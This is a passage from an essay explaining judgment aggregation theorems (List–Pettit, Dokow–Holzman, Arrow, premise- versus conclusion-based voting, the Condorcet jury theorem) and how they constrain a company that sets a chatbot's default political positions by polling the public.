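Some apparent inconsistency is also deliberate. Brams and colleagues point out that a legislator who wants no regulation might vote against each of three levels of regulation, hoping that all three fail, even when the votes are framed as comparisons between them. Respondents who knew their answers would shape a chatbot could do something similar.

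### Whether discussion helps

If contradictions arise because people see an issue in different ways, discussion might reduce them by getting people to agree on what the issue is about, even if they still disagree on the answer. For example, two people can both see a car ban as a choice between health and freedom of movement and still disagree about whether to support it.

List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* with data from Deliberative Polls, which ask people for their views before and after they discuss an issue. The test used *single-peakedness*, the counterpart of alignment for rankings of options. Rankings are single-peaked if the options can be put in one order, such as from low to high taxes, so that each person likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite in either direction.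 When everyone's rankings fit the same order, majorities cannot prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

After discussion, the participants' rankings were closer to single-peaked, especially on issues that had received little public attention and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. List, Luskin and colleagues also report that participants did not generally agree more on the substance, so they were not simply converging on one opinion. This is encouraging for a company consulting the public on obscure questions, but less so for abortion or migration, where people have already decided what the argument is about. The study is also only indirect evidence about the car ban, because it measured rankings of policies, and single-peaked rankings don't guarantee that people's views on the reasons have a similar structure.

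According to a summary by PoliSciData, Rafiee Rad and Roy found in 2021 that deliberation can also lead to irrational group preferences if the participants hold strong opinions and cling to them.

Siebe (2024) argues in *The interdependence of social deliberation and judgment aggregation* that the value of discussion also depends on how the votes are counted afterwards. List's model illustrates this. Suppose both reasons for the car ban are true, and each voter has a 60% chance of judging each one correctly. A large electorate that votes on the reasons will get both right without any discussion. If it votes directly on the ban, it will get the answer wrong, because only 36% of voters accept both reasons. Discussion that raised the 60% to 75% would increase support for the ban to 56%, enough for the direct vote to give the right answer, but it would barely improve the accuracy of the vote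 on the reasons.

Siebe goes further and presents two models in which discussion makes individuals more competent but the group less competent. A simple example, not taken from Siebe, shows how this can happen. If 1,001 people each have an independent 60% chance of being right, their majority is almost always right. If they talk until they all share one opinion, and that opinion has a 70% chance of being right, each person's chance of being right rises from 60% to 70%, but the majority's falls from nearly 100% to 70%.

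### Hundreds of issues, several countries

A model needs default positions on far more than one conclusion and its reasons. For a company with several hundred issues, the important question is how likely contradictions are on more complicated agendas, which Liu and Xia list as an open question. Even a low risk for each group of linked issues could add up to a high overall risk. If an agenda contained 30 such groups, each with a 2% chance of contradictory majorities, and the groups were independent, the chance of at least one contradiction would be about 45%. At the one-in-eight rate, it would be about 98%. Neither rate comes from real opinions, and real groups of issues are not independent, so the true figure could be much lower or higher.

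Pooling voters from several countries can produce inconsistent majority positions even when the majority positions within each country are consistent. Suppose two countries of equal size are considering the car ban. In each, 20% of voters accept both reasons and want the ban. The other 80% in the first country think the harm is serious but not enough reason for a ban, while the other 80% in the second think serious harm would be enough but that these cars don't cause it. Each country's majority positions are consistent, and both countries oppose the ban. A company that pooled their votes for a single worldwide model would find 60% support for each reason and 80% opposition to the ban.

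## Which requirements on a method of aggregation cannot all be met?

List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no rule for combining votes can meet all of four requirements. Issue-by-issue majority, which gives contradictory results in the car-ban city, meets the first three (apart from ties) and fails the last. A company has no control over how its voters divide, but it can replace the rule with one that demands more or fewer votes than a majority, or with a formula that nobody has tried yet. Any such replacement will still fail at least one of the four requirements.

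### List and Pettit's theorem

A rule *F* takes the voters' judgment sets *J*₁, …, *J*ₙ and returns a judgment set *J* for the group. Let *D* be the set of all complete and consistent judgment sets on the agenda.

| Requirement | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule gives a result for every combination of complete and consistent judgment sets. | *F* has a value for every list (*J*₁, …, *J*ₙ) drawn from *D*. |
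| Anonymity | It makes no difference which voter holds which views. | *F*(*J*₁, …, *J*ₙ) = *F*(*K*₁, …, *K*ₙ) if the *K*s are the *J*s in another order. |
| Systematicity | The group's position on a proposition depends only on the votes on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition. | There is one function *f* such that *x* is in *J* exactly when *f*(*d*₁(*x*), …, *d*ₙ(*x*)) = 1, where *d*ᵢ(*x*) is 1 if voter *i* accepts *x* and 0 otherwise. |
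| Collective rationality | The group's judgment set is complete and consistent. | *J* is in *D*. |

With two or more voters, no rule meets all four requirements if the agenda contains two unconnected propositions and a third that is true exactly when both of them are. The car-ban agenda is an example, because everyone agrees that *q* is true exactly when *p* and *r* both are.

Three voters, one from each bloc, are enough for a proof. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of votes for a proposition matters, and the same number has the same effect on every proposition. Voters A and B accept *p*, A and C accept *r*, and B and C accept not-*q*, so each of these propositions has two votes.

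Either two votes out of three are enough for the group to accept a proposition, or they are not. If they are, the group accepts *p*, *r* and not-*q*, which is the familiar contradiction. If they are not, the group accepts none of the three, and because its judgment set has to be complete, it accepts not-*p*, not-*r* and *q*. This is also a contradiction, because the group wants the ban while rejecting both reasons for it.

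The argument also works for a larger odd number of voters if the extra voters come in pairs, one who accepts all three propositions and one who rejects all three. Each pair adds one vote to each of *p*, *r* and not-*q*, so the three still have equal support. With an even number of voters, a tie on the ban is enough, because *q* and not-*q* then have equal support and the group must accept both or neither.

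The proof doesn't assume that the larger side wins, so it also excludes rules such as always siding with the minority. But it shows only that every rule fails for some combination of views. In the car-ban city, where the blocs are unequal, a rule could avoid the contradiction by letting majorities of 65% and 80% win but not one of 55%. The model would then say that the cars do serious harm, that this is not enough reason for a ban, and that there should be no ban. The same rule would fail in a city with three equal blocs.

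### What is left for the car ban

Systematicity is the easiest of the four to criticize. It combines independence with *neutrality*, the requirement that the same votes have the same effect on every proposition. A company might reasonably require more votes to accept a ban than to accept a claim about fumes. Later theorists therefore dropped neutrality and kept independence. They also replaced anonymity with the much weaker requirement that the rule not be a dictatorship, in which one voter's judgment set always becomes the group's. Finally, they added a unanimity requirement, that the group accept any proposition every voter accepts.

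Some rules for the car ban meet these requirements, but they are not attractive. To see which, suppose that everybody accepts *r*. Then the same people accept *p* and *q*, and the group must accept both or neither. So any set of voters that can carry *p* can also carry *q*, and vice versa. The same reasoning applies to *r*.

Now let one set of voters accept *p* and another set accept *r*. The voters who accept *q* are those in both sets, and the group must accept *q* exactly when it accepts *p* and *r*. The overlap of two sets can therefore carry a proposition exactly when each set can. So there is one smallest set of voters that can carry a proposition, and other sets can do so only if they contain it. The group accepts a proposition exactly when every member of this smallest set, called an *oligarchy*, accepts it, so any one member can block a proposition and nobody else's vote counts.

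The only oligarchy that treats voters equally includes all of them. In the car-ban city, the model would then deny that petrol cars do serious harm, although 65% of voters think they do, and it would still deny it if every resident but one believed it. A smaller oligarchy, such as a panel of nine, could agree more often, but it would leave out the rest of the city.

Nehring and Puppe (2007), in *Consistent Judgement Aggregation*, show that the bias towards "no" comes from the way the reasons combine. If either of two reasons is enough, as in the criminal appeal, the bias is towards "yes", and a single oligarch who accepts one ground can get both that ground and the verdict accepted. A model with such a rule would lean against policies that need all of their reasons and towards policies that need only one, though no voter would have chosen that lean.

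### When only a dictator is left

Suppose the car-ban agenda has a fourth proposition, that the city should hold an inquiry into traffic, and everyone agrees that it should do so if at least one of *p* and *r* is true. Because of the ban, the group accepts *p* only if every oligarch does, but because of the inquiry, it accepts *p* if even one does. Both conditions can hold only if there is exactly one oligarch, who is then a dictator.

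A single conclusion can have the same effect. Suppose everyone thinks the city should ban the cars if they do serious harm and people can get to the centre by bus or by bicycle. The "and" pulls towards no and the "or" pulls towards yes. Nehring and Puppe prove that when a conclusion depends on several unconnected reasons, oligarchies of more than one person survive only if exactly one combination of answers to the reasons makes the conclusion true, or exactly one makes it false. Here three combinations out of eight make it true and five make it false, so only dictatorship is left. (Their proof also assumes that extra support for a proposition never counts against it.)

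*Aggregation of binary evaluations* (Dokow and Holzman, 2010) identifies exactly the agendas for which only dictatorships meet the requirements. Its main condition, taken from Nehring and Puppe, concerns chains of inference. One position *leads to* another if some minimal inconsistent set contains the first and the negation of the second. For example, accepting *p* leads to accepting *q* because anyone who also accepts *r* must then accept *q*. An agenda is *totally blocked* if chains of such steps connect every position to every other, even a proposition to its own negation.

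The car-ban agenda is not totally blocked, because rejecting one proposition on it never requires accepting another. Accepting one can require rejecting another, since anyone who rejects the ban and accepts *p* must reject *r*. Adding the inquiry to the agenda supplies the missing step from rejection to acceptance, since anyone who wants the inquiry and rejects *p* must accept *r*.

By these steps, a set of voters that can carry one position can also carry any position it leads to. On a totally blocked agenda, the same sets of voters can therefore carry every position, so neutrality follows even though it was not assumed. Suppose a set of voters that can carry any position is split into two parts. One part rejects only *p* (as bloc C does), the other rejects only *r* (as bloc B does), and everyone else rejects only not-*q* (as bloc A does). The two parts together carry not-*q*. If neither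 part could carry a position alone, neither could get *p* or *r* rejected, and the group would accept *p*, *r* and not-*q*, which are inconsistent. So one of the parts can carry a position alone. Splitting repeatedly, starting with the whole electorate, leads to a single voter, and Dokow and Holzman show that this voter prevails whatever the others think.

Their theorem has one exception, for agendas on which every restriction concerns whether the number of accepted propositions is odd or even. An example is an agenda with three propositions: the city should ban petrol cars, it should ban petrol vans, and it should treat the two alike. With three voters, a rule that accepts a proposition only if one or three of them accept it always gives consistent results on this agenda. But a proposition with one supporter would be rejected if it gained a second, so the exception is of little practical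 use.

Adding a question to a questionnaire can change which theorem applies. Mongin compares two versions of the contract case. The agenda is not totally blocked if the judges take as given the legal rule that connects the two points to the verdict. If they also vote on that rule, the agenda becomes totally blocked and dictatorship is the only method left. A company would make the same change if it asked voters whether the ban follows from the two reasons.

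Even unconnected issues can lead to an impossibility if independence also applies to combinations of them. *Judgment aggregation: (im)possibility theorems* (Dietrich 2006) considers a stronger form of independence that covers everything the group's positions imply, including propositions such as "we should pass both the budget and the trade agreement". On any agenda with two propositions that are not trivially related, the only complete and consistent rules that satisfy it are dictatorships and rules that return the same result whatever the votes. Users can ask a chatbot about any combination of policies, so a company cannot avoid both kinds of rule if it wants every possible answer to match a separate vote, and at least some of the model's answers have to follow from its other answers.

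### Arrow's theorem as a special case

The best-known result of this type is an older one about rankings. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that when voters rank three or more options, only a dictatorship can always produce a coherent group ranking, respect unanimous preferences, and rank each pair of options solely by how voters rank that pair.

A ranking is a set of judgments of the form "this is better than that". Suppose the options for petrol cars are a ban, a charge and no action. Each of the three pairs of options gives a yes-or-no question, so there are eight possible sets of answers. Six of these are rankings, and the other two are cycles, such as judging a ban better than a charge, a charge better than no action, and no action better than a ban. When rankings are treated as sets of judgments in this way, Arrow's condition on pairs is the same as independence.

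The agenda is totally blocked, as a chain from one judgment to its opposite illustrates:

1. "A ban is better than a charge" leads to "a ban is better than no action", if a charge is better than no action.
2. "A ban is better than no action" leads to "a charge is better than no action", if a charge is better than a ban.
3. "A charge is better than no action" leads to "a charge is better than a ban", if no action is better than a ban.

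The exception for odd and even numbers doesn't apply, because restrictions of that type always leave a power of two (2, 4, 8 and so on), and three options have six possible rankings. The only method left is therefore a dictatorship. Dokow and Holzman derive Arrow's theorem this way for three or more options, provided that nobody ranks two options as equal. Arrow allowed ties, and Mongin notes that the full theorem requires a longer derivation.

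The translation does not work as well in the other direction. List and Pettit explain in a second paper that a voter's judgment set shows which complete set of positions the voter likes best, but not how the voter would rank the others. A company can't learn from bloc B's answers whether bloc B would rather the model adopt bloc A's views or bloc C's.

### The same limits for numbers

A company might hope to escape these theorems by asking how much instead of yes or no. Dietrich and List proved in 2026 that this does not help. In their model each voter gives every issue a value, which can be a yes, a grade or a tax rate, and the rule has to meet six conditions:

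- *Universality*: it gives a result for every combination of consistent answers.
- *Collective rationality*: the result is always consistent.
- *Anonymity*: it treats voters equally.
- *Pairwise neutrality*: if the voters split into two camps and one camp's answers win, the same camp would still win if the two camps exchanged answers.
- *Issuewise independence*: the result on each issue depends only on the voters' answers on that issue.
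- *Reinforcement monotonicity*: if a voter switches to exactly the answers the group has reached, the group's answers stay the same.

No rule meets all six requirements when the problem is *non-simple*, meaning that some values for three or more issues are inconsistent together but become consistent when any one of them is left open. This extends the idea of a minimal inconsistent set from yes-or-no answers to values of any kind. The experts' medians for productivity, employment and GDP are an example, since any two are compatible but all three are not.

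The theorem applies to numbers because its six conditions refer only to which combinations of values are consistent and who holds them, not to votes for and against or to arithmetic. Yes-or-no questions are the special case with two possible values.

Medians meet every condition except collective rationality. Averages gave consistent targets for spending, revenue and the deficit, but they are not a counterexample because they fail reinforcement monotonicity. If the first bloc in that example replaced its own targets with the averages (45%, 43.3% and 1.7% of GDP), the averages would move again, to 43.3%, 41.1% and 2.2%.

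### Giving up one requirement at a time

If a company gives up universal domain, it can keep issue-by-issue majority and rely on its voters' judgments to produce consistent majorities. It would not know whether they did until it counted the votes, and if they did not, it would need another rule.

A group can give up anonymity without letting one person decide everything. List and Pettit suggest an official who steps in only when the votes conflict, and whose decisions members can appeal. In the car-ban city, that official would choose which of three majorities to overrule. A company would give its staff this role if they made the public's answers consistent before training, and their choice would determine the position on the ban.

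A company can give up respect for unanimity by fixing some of the model's positions itself. For example, it could decide that the model will oppose the ban and deny that serious harm is enough reason for one. The public would then vote only on whether the cars do serious harm. The model's positions would always be consistent, every vote on that question would count equally, and independence would hold. But the model would oppose the ban even if every voter wanted it.

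The company gains little by giving up neutrality alone. If it keeps independence, anonymity and respect for unanimity, the only rule left for the car-ban agenda is to answer yes to a question only when everyone does.

If completeness is dropped, the model can decline to take a position where support is too low, which is easier for a chatbot than for a court. Dropping consistency lets it keep all three majority positions. List and Pettit also consider a group that accepts *p*, *r* and not-*q* but never draws the conclusion from its reasons, and so never accepts both a proposition and its negation. They find this as unattractive as open contradiction. It would be an especially poor defence for a chatbot, because its users can draw the conclusion themselves.

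Reinforcement monotonicity matters mainly for numbers, because a company that gives it up can use averages.

### Whether to give up independence

Dietrich and List regard their first four conditions as hard to drop and the last two as more open to dispute. They ask why a panel's estimate of GDP should ignore its members' views on productivity and employment, which seem relevant. Similarly, under independence, the votes on the fumes cannot affect the model's position on the ban, even though every voter thinks the two are connected.

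List and Pettit give a deeper argument. A rule that satisfies both independence and anonymity can use only the totals for each proposition. Voters in a second hypothetical city answer as follows.

| Share of voters | *p*: serious harm | *r*: enough reason | *q*: ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | Yes | Yes | No |
| 20% | No | No | Yes |
| 10% | Yes | No | No |
| 15% | No | No | No |
| Support | 65% | 55% | 20% |

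The totals are the same as in the car-ban city, but here three quarters of the voters contradict themselves. A rule that uses only the totals cannot distinguish the two cities. It ignores whether individual voters are consistent, which helps explain why it can't guarantee consistent results. List and Pettit credit Donald Saari with the same point about rankings. They accept that it can be read either as a reason to reject independence or as an explanation of why reasonable requirements conflict.

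The main argument for independence is that it protects the result from manipulation, both by voters who misreport their views and by whoever writes the questions. Mongin considers it easier to defend than systematicity for this reason. If the group's position on the ban depends only on votes about the ban, nobody can change it by adding a question about noise. Independence also lets a company ask different people different questions, update one position without reopening the others, and justify each position by pointing to a single vote.

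Dietrich proposes a compromise that requires independence only for the reasons. But according to a theorem Mongin describes, if the rule must still respect unanimity on everything, including the conclusions, then on richly connected agendas one voter dictates the group's position on all the reasons. The example of the three workers and their safety device shows why the two requirements are hard to combine, since the workers' majorities on the reasons conflicted with their unanimous vote on the conclusion.

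For a model's default positions, the case against independence seems stronger. Users ask a chatbot for its reasons, and its answer about the ban can reliably fit those reasons only if they can influence the answer. The loss of protection still matters, especially on issues where organised groups care about the model's answers. A company that gives up independence also still has to choose which rule to use.

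| Requirement given up | What the company can do | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | Use issue-by-issue majority and rely on voters to line up | No usable result in a city like the car-ban one |
| Anonymity | Let a person or panel resolve contradictions | The panel decides whether the model supports the ban |
| Respect for unanimity | Fix some positions itself and put the others to a vote | The model may oppose something every voter wants |
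| Neutrality alone | Require unanimity for every yes on the car-ban agenda | One resident can make the model deny that the cars do serious harm |
| Completeness | Take a position only where support is high enough | The model has no position on many disputed questions |
| Consistency | Keep every majority position | The model's reasons contradict its conclusions |
| Reinforcement monotonicity | Average numerical answers | Works only for some links between quantities, and rewards exaggeration |
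| Independence | Derive some positions from others, or choose a consistent judgment set as a whole | The result depends on which method the company picks, and is easier to manipulate |

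## Should people vote on the reasons or on the policies?

A company that gives up independence can put some propositions to a vote and work out the others from the results. In the car-ban city, it could ask voters about the two reasons and deduce the model's position on the ban. It could also drop the reasons from the agenda and ask only about the ban.

### The two procedures step by step

The *premise-based procedure* works as follows:

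1. Choose some propositions on the agenda as premises.
2. Accept each premise, or its negation, if more than half of the voters accept it.
3. Accept whatever else on the agenda follows from the accepted premises.

The *conclusion-based procedure* starts from the other end:

1. Choose some propositions, usually the policies, as conclusions.
2. Accept each conclusion, or its negation, if more than half of the voters accept it.
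3. Take no position on anything else.

*The premiss-based approach to judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and Mongin, 2010) defines both procedures. The premise-based procedure accepts every premise, or negation of a premise, that more than half of the voters accept, along with every conclusion that these together entail. Conclusions here are all the propositions on the agenda that are neither premises nor their negations. The conclusion-based procedure accepts every conclusion that more than half of the voters accept.

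| | *p*: serious harm | *r*: enough reason | *q*: ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 65% | 55% | 20% |
| Vote on the reasons | Yes | Yes | Yes (deduced) |
| Vote on the policy | No position | No position | No |

If the city votes on the reasons, the model can explain its position, but it supports a ban that 80% of voters reject. Voting on the policy instead makes the model agree with the 80%, but it then can't explain its position when a user asks.

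A chatbot would find it hard to stay silent about the reasons, because people will ask it about petrol fumes whether or not the company has polled anyone on them. Suppose it answers, from the medical evidence, that the fumes do serious harm. Everyone in the city agrees that serious harm and "enough reason" together require a ban, so if the chatbot opposes the ban, it has to deny that the harm is enough reason. It would then hold a view on *r* that 55% of voters reject and that nobody chose for it.

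Existing ways of shaping models roughly resemble the two procedures. When members of the public write principles for a model, they are voting on something like reasons, and when they rank its answers, on something like conclusions.

### When the results are consistent

Ties aside, the premise-based procedure always gives a complete and consistent judgment set if the premises are logically independent, so that every combination of answers to them is possible, and if they settle everything else on the agenda. Consistency requires slightly less than independence. Dietrich and Mongin point out that with an odd number of voters, it is enough that no minimal inconsistent set of premises has three or more members.

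The second condition ensures that the votes on the reasons always settle the policy. The two reasons settle the car ban only because the voters think the city should ban the cars exactly when both reasons hold. If some voters would also ban the cars because of the noise, a majority against *p* would not settle the ban, and the model would have no position on it. Dietrich and Mongin think premises that settle everything are "exceptional".

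Asking voters about the connecting rule as well doesn't necessarily help. Suppose a majority denies that the fumes do serious harm and also denies that the city should ban the cars exactly when both reasons hold. In textbook logic, "exactly when" means only that two statements are both true or both false, so these two answers imply that the city should ban the cars. Hardly anyone who gave those answers would accept that. On a more natural reading of the rule, which Dietrich and Mongin prefer for legal cases, the answers imply nothing about the ban.

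The conclusion-based procedure is consistent when the conclusions do not constrain one another. A single policy on the ballot trivially meets this condition, but multiple policies often do not. Suppose everyone in another city agrees that banning petrol cars would require either more buses or a tram line, and suppose the city's voters form three equal blocs.

| | Ban petrol cars | Run more buses | Build a tram line |
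|---|---|---|---|
| First bloc | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second bloc | Yes | No | Yes |
| Third bloc | No | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | No | No |

All three questions are about policy, so a company that used the conclusion-based procedure would put all three to a vote. Its model would support a ban and oppose both ways of replacing the cars. The procedure is issue-by-issue majority voting on a shorter agenda, and it avoids contradictions only if shortening the agenda removes the logical links that cause them.

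### When a policy is also a reason

On a long agenda, many propositions are both premises and conclusions. The car ban follows from views about health and freedom, but it is also a reason for other policies. Suppose the voters of the original city also consider whether drivers could afford to switch to electric cars on their own, and whether the city should give them grants. They all agree that the city should give grants if and only if it bans petrol cars and drivers could not afford to switch on their own.

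| | Share of voters | Serious harm | Enough reason | Ban | Drivers can't afford to switch | Grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc A | 20% | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Bloc B | 45% | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Bloc C | 35% | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Support | | 65% | 55% | 20% | 80% | 0% |

Bloc A wants the ban but thinks drivers can pay for their own cars. The other two blocs think drivers can't, but they oppose the ban and see no need for grants without it. Each of the three basic reasons wins a majority, so the model supports the ban and, because of the ban, the grants, even though no voter wants the grants.

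If the company starts a step later and votes on the ban directly, it rejects the ban and therefore the grants. If it treats the ban as a premise alongside the two reasons for it, the original contradiction returns. Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, call the premise-based procedure "unstable" because its result depends on how far back in the argument the voting starts. In their example, a group rejects each of four claims, A, B, C and D, but has majorities for "A or B" and for "C or D". The group must then reject "(A or B) and (C or D)" if it votes on the four claims, but accept it if it votes on the two combinations.

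With only two reasons, a vote on the reasons can't override a unanimous electorate in this way. If nobody accepts both, their supporters are different people, and two separate groups can't each contain more than half of the voters. With three reasons it can, as with the workers' safety device. Another way of counting the votes on each reason would not solve this, because on richly connected agendas, any rule that decides each reason separately and never overrides a unanimous vote makes one voter a dictator over the reasons. Dietrich and Mongin prove that the same result holds with fewer connections if the rule also judges all the premises and their negations by the same standard and always reaches a complete and consistent result. Some minimal inconsistent set must still contain at least three premises, and some such set must become consistent when two of its premises are negated.

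The grants example shows why. Suppose two groups of voters can each get the rule to accept a reason, even if everyone else rejects it. Let only the first group accept the harm, let only the second accept that harm is enough reason, and let everyone except the voters who are in both groups accept that drivers can't afford to switch. No voter accepts all three reasons, so everybody opposes the grants, and the rule must oppose them too. Since the rule accepts the first two reasons, it has to reject the third. Only the voters in both groups reject the third reason, so they can determine the rule's position by themselves.

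As in the argument about oligarchies, it follows that there is one smallest group that can carry a position, and that any group that can carry one must include everyone in that smallest group. If two of its members disagreed, neither side would include the whole group, so neither could win. But the rule always produces a winner, so the smallest group must be a single voter.

The solution is to let the group override unanimous votes on conclusions. Mongin (2014) notes in *A Logical Tour of Judgment Aggregation Theory* that deciding the basic propositions first and deducing the rest works well if the rule has to respect unanimity only on those propositions. The drawback is that this occasionally produces a policy like the grants.

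List describes a more flexible method in *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*. The company chooses an order for all the propositions and decides them one at a time. If the positions it has already adopted settle a proposition, it deduces the answer. Otherwise, it follows the majority. The result is consistent on any agenda, including one where policies are also reasons, but it depends heavily on the order. In the original car-ban city, whichever proposition comes third follows from the first two, so there are only three possible outcomes.

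| Propositions taken first | Serious harm | Enough reason | Ban | Same views as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two reasons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Bloc A (20%) |
| The harm and the ban | Yes | No | No | Bloc B (45%) |
| "Enough reason" and the ban | No | Yes | No | Bloc C (35%) |

Whoever sets the order therefore decides which bloc's opinions the model adopts. Under the premise-based procedure, it adopts those of the smallest of the three blocs. The last order is also worrying because it makes the model deny a health risk that 65% of voters believe in, just to keep its other two answers consistent.

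### Which procedure is more likely to be right?

Some political questions have correct answers, and for these a company might prefer the procedure that finds them more often. Bovens and Rabinowicz compare the two procedures using the *Condorcet jury theorem*. Suppose each voter has the same better-than-even chance of judging a claim correctly, and the voters judge independently. Then a majority of an odd number of voters is more likely to be right than any one of them, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the number of voters grows.

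Suppose, for now, that both reasons for the car ban have right answers, and that each voter is again right about each reason with a probability of 0.6, independently of the other. With 101 voters, the probability that the majority is right about one reason is

Σ C(101, *k*) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 51 to 101,

where C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of 101. This comes to about 0.98. The probability that the majorities are right about both reasons is therefore about 0.98², or 0.96.

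If both reasons are true, each voter has only a 36% chance of supporting the ban, as before. A direct vote passes the ban if at least 51 of the 101 voters support it, which happens in about one in 500 votes.

| Which reasons are true | Chance that one voter is right about the ban | Vote on the reasons is right about the ban | Vote on the ban is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 36% | 96% | 0.2% |
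| Only one | 76% | 98% | almost 100% |
| Neither | 84% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The direct vote looks impressive in the last two rows only because it almost always rejects the ban, whatever the facts. List compares such a procedure to a medical test that comes back negative for every patient, which is useless even though it is never wrong about the healthy ones.

Bovens and Rabinowicz give each procedure a single overall score, its chance of reaching the right answer when nobody knows in advance which reasons are true. If each reason is as likely to be true as false, the vote on the reasons scores about 98% here and the direct vote about 75%. The direct vote scores better only when each reason has less than about a 5% chance of being true, because "no" is then nearly always correct. List's objection is that this method can reward a procedure just for answering "no", in the same way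 that a test that is always negative would score very well for a rare disease. The objection seems right for a chatbot, because people want to know its position on this particular ban, and answering "no" to everything would be correct quite often without telling them anything.

The direct vote does better with few voters. If there are three voters, each judges a reason correctly 60% of the time, and each reason is equally likely to be true or false, the direct vote is right 73% of the time and the vote on the reasons 71%. Bovens and Rabinowicz explain that people who vote directly are more likely to be right by mistake. If one reason is true and the other false, someone who gets both wrong still correctly opposes the ban. If an answer counts only when it was reached without any mistake, the vote on the reasons is always ahead. The direct vote's advantage with few voters matters to a company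 that relies on a panel of three experts, but hardly at all to one that polls an electorate.

List describes a more important exception, in which people can judge a conclusion better than the reasons for it. Suppose a hospital is unsafe exactly when at least one of its ten departments is failing. If one is failing, each resident has a 60% chance of realizing that something is wrong, but at most a 20% chance of blaming any particular department. If none is failing, each resident has a 60% chance of saying so. A vote of 101 residents on the hospital as a whole is right about 98% of the time in both cases. A vote on each department would almost certainly clear all ten even if one was failing, and a model that deduced its position from those results would tell people that an unsafe hospital was safe. List's own examples are a space shuttle with a faulty component and a panel of scientists who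 can tell that the climate is warming without agreeing on the cause.

Wrongly approving a policy and wrongly rejecting it are often not equally bad. A vote on the reasons approves a policy more readily than a direct vote when the policy needs all of its reasons, and less readily when any one reason is enough. List would choose the procedure that is less likely to make the worse error. If three judges all want to send a defendant to prison, but each for a different crime, the court should vote on the crimes and convict of none of them, because a wrongful conviction is the worse error. If the same judges all think a trial was unfair, each because of a different flaw, the votes have the same pattern, but the judges should vote directly on the retrial and grant it.

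### Questions with no right answer

It is largely a factual question whether petrol cars seriously harm health. But whether serious harm justifies a ban depends on how much people value health and freedom of movement, and there may be no right answer. If there is none, the 60% in the calculation doesn't apply to *r*, and the jury theorem gives no reason to prefer either procedure on that question.

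Some philosophers believe that moral claims are true or false in much the same way as factual ones. They could still apply the theorem to *r*, but they would have to show that voters are right about such claims more than half the time, and there is no agreed way to check. If each of the 101 voters had a 40% chance of being right, the majority would be right only about 2% of the time. Bovens and Rabinowicz offer a more modest defence of looking for right answers. They observe that people who lose a vote often think the majority made a mistake about the common good, even when they accept that it had the right to decide. This shows that people treat political questions as having right answers, but not that majorities find them.

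Even on factual questions, a vote is rarely the best evidence available. Voters who read the same news don't judge independently, and a company can consult studies of air pollution instead of polling people about it. This suggests a different approach, in which the company settles the factual premises with evidence and the value judgments by vote, then deduces the policy from both.

In the car-ban city, the case for overruling the 80% majority against the ban depends on whether the cars in fact do serious harm, which neither procedure checks. If the evidence shows that the harm is serious, bloc C, 35% of the city, opposes the ban because of a factual mistake. By its own standards it should support the ban, and together with bloc A it would make up 55% of voters. If the evidence shows that the harm is slight, 65% of the city is mistaken about the fumes, no bloc's principles justify a ban,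 and the premise-based procedure leads to a ban that nobody would support if they knew the facts.

The division works less well where experts disagree, as they do about many economic policies. The company would then choose the policy by choosing which experts to believe.

### The case for voting on reasons, and the objection to it

Pettit prefers voting on reasons, but his argument doesn't depend on whether this finds the truth. He defends a republican theory of politics, in which people are free only if nobody can interfere arbitrarily in their lives. A state has to interfere, by taxing and punishing, so its citizens must be able to contest what it does. To do that, they need to know the reasons for a decision, be able to question them, and expect a fair hearing.

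A vote on the policy alone makes this difficult, because the result depends on which reasons have majority support and on how far those majorities overlap. A citizen can argue that the fumes are harmless or that freedom matters more, but cannot dispute that only 20% of the city accepts both reasons. Pettit also thinks the group itself should answer for its reasons, because it outlasts its members and often has too many of them to question one by one.

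Pettit had committees, parties and governments in mind, but his argument also fits a chatbot fairly well. A user can question the model at any hour, but can't question the thousands of people whose votes shaped its default position. If the model supports the ban because of the fumes, a user can give it a reason to reconsider by producing a study that shows the fumes are harmless. The study would give it no such reason if its position were only the result of a vote on the ban.

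The obvious objection is that four fifths of the city oppose the ban. A model that claimed to speak for these voters but recommended the ban to each of them would misrepresent them on the question they probably care about most. Pettit (2004), in *Depoliticizing Democracy*, grants that the deliberative and democratic parts of deliberative democracy often conflict.

Most political majorities include people who vote for the same party for incompatible reasons, and few people think this invalidates the result. This answers the objection that the 80% is not a united majority because blocs B and C reject each other's arguments against the ban.

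List sets out a case for leaving people's reasons private. Almost everyone may want to protect a forest, some for its beauty, some for its wildlife, and some because they believe God made it. If the state declared that it was protecting God's creation, it would offend atheists who had been happy with the policy. When people already agree on a decision, an official reason adds nothing to it. They may never agree on a reason, and trying to settle on one can divide them. Similarly, a model whose makers had put the philosophical basis of human rights to a vote would offend users who believed in human rights on some other basis. Voters also have less incentive to misstate their views when the company asks them only about the policy.

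Pettit's better reply is that a group can insist on having consistent reasons without always letting the votes on those reasons decide the verdict. When the votes conflict, it can keep its verdict and revise one of the reasons. In a case like the criminal appeal, where most of the judges think the trial was defective but neither ground has a majority, they could give their agreement on a retrial more weight than either vote on the grounds and revise one of those votes. They could also vote on the single question of whether *either* flaw occurred, or decide in advance to dismiss a ground of appeal only if all of them reject it.

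In the car-ban city, this would let the model oppose the ban and give a reason. The model would most naturally reject "enough reason", the premise with the smaller majority, and say that the harm is serious but people should be free to drive. That seems more defensible than either procedure on its own. It overrules 55% of voters on one question, whereas the premise-based procedure overrules 80%, and it gives users a reason they can challenge. It also shows that Pettit's argument supports consistency more strongly than it supports the premise-based procedure. However, it doesn't include a rule for deciding which vote to revise when there are hundreds.

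Voting on reasons is also difficult in practice because a large electorate seldom agrees on which reasons settle a policy. A company could perhaps get such agreement on a narrow question with a few well-known arguments on each side, but for abortion or migration, choosing which premises to list would itself be a political decision.

### What people prefer

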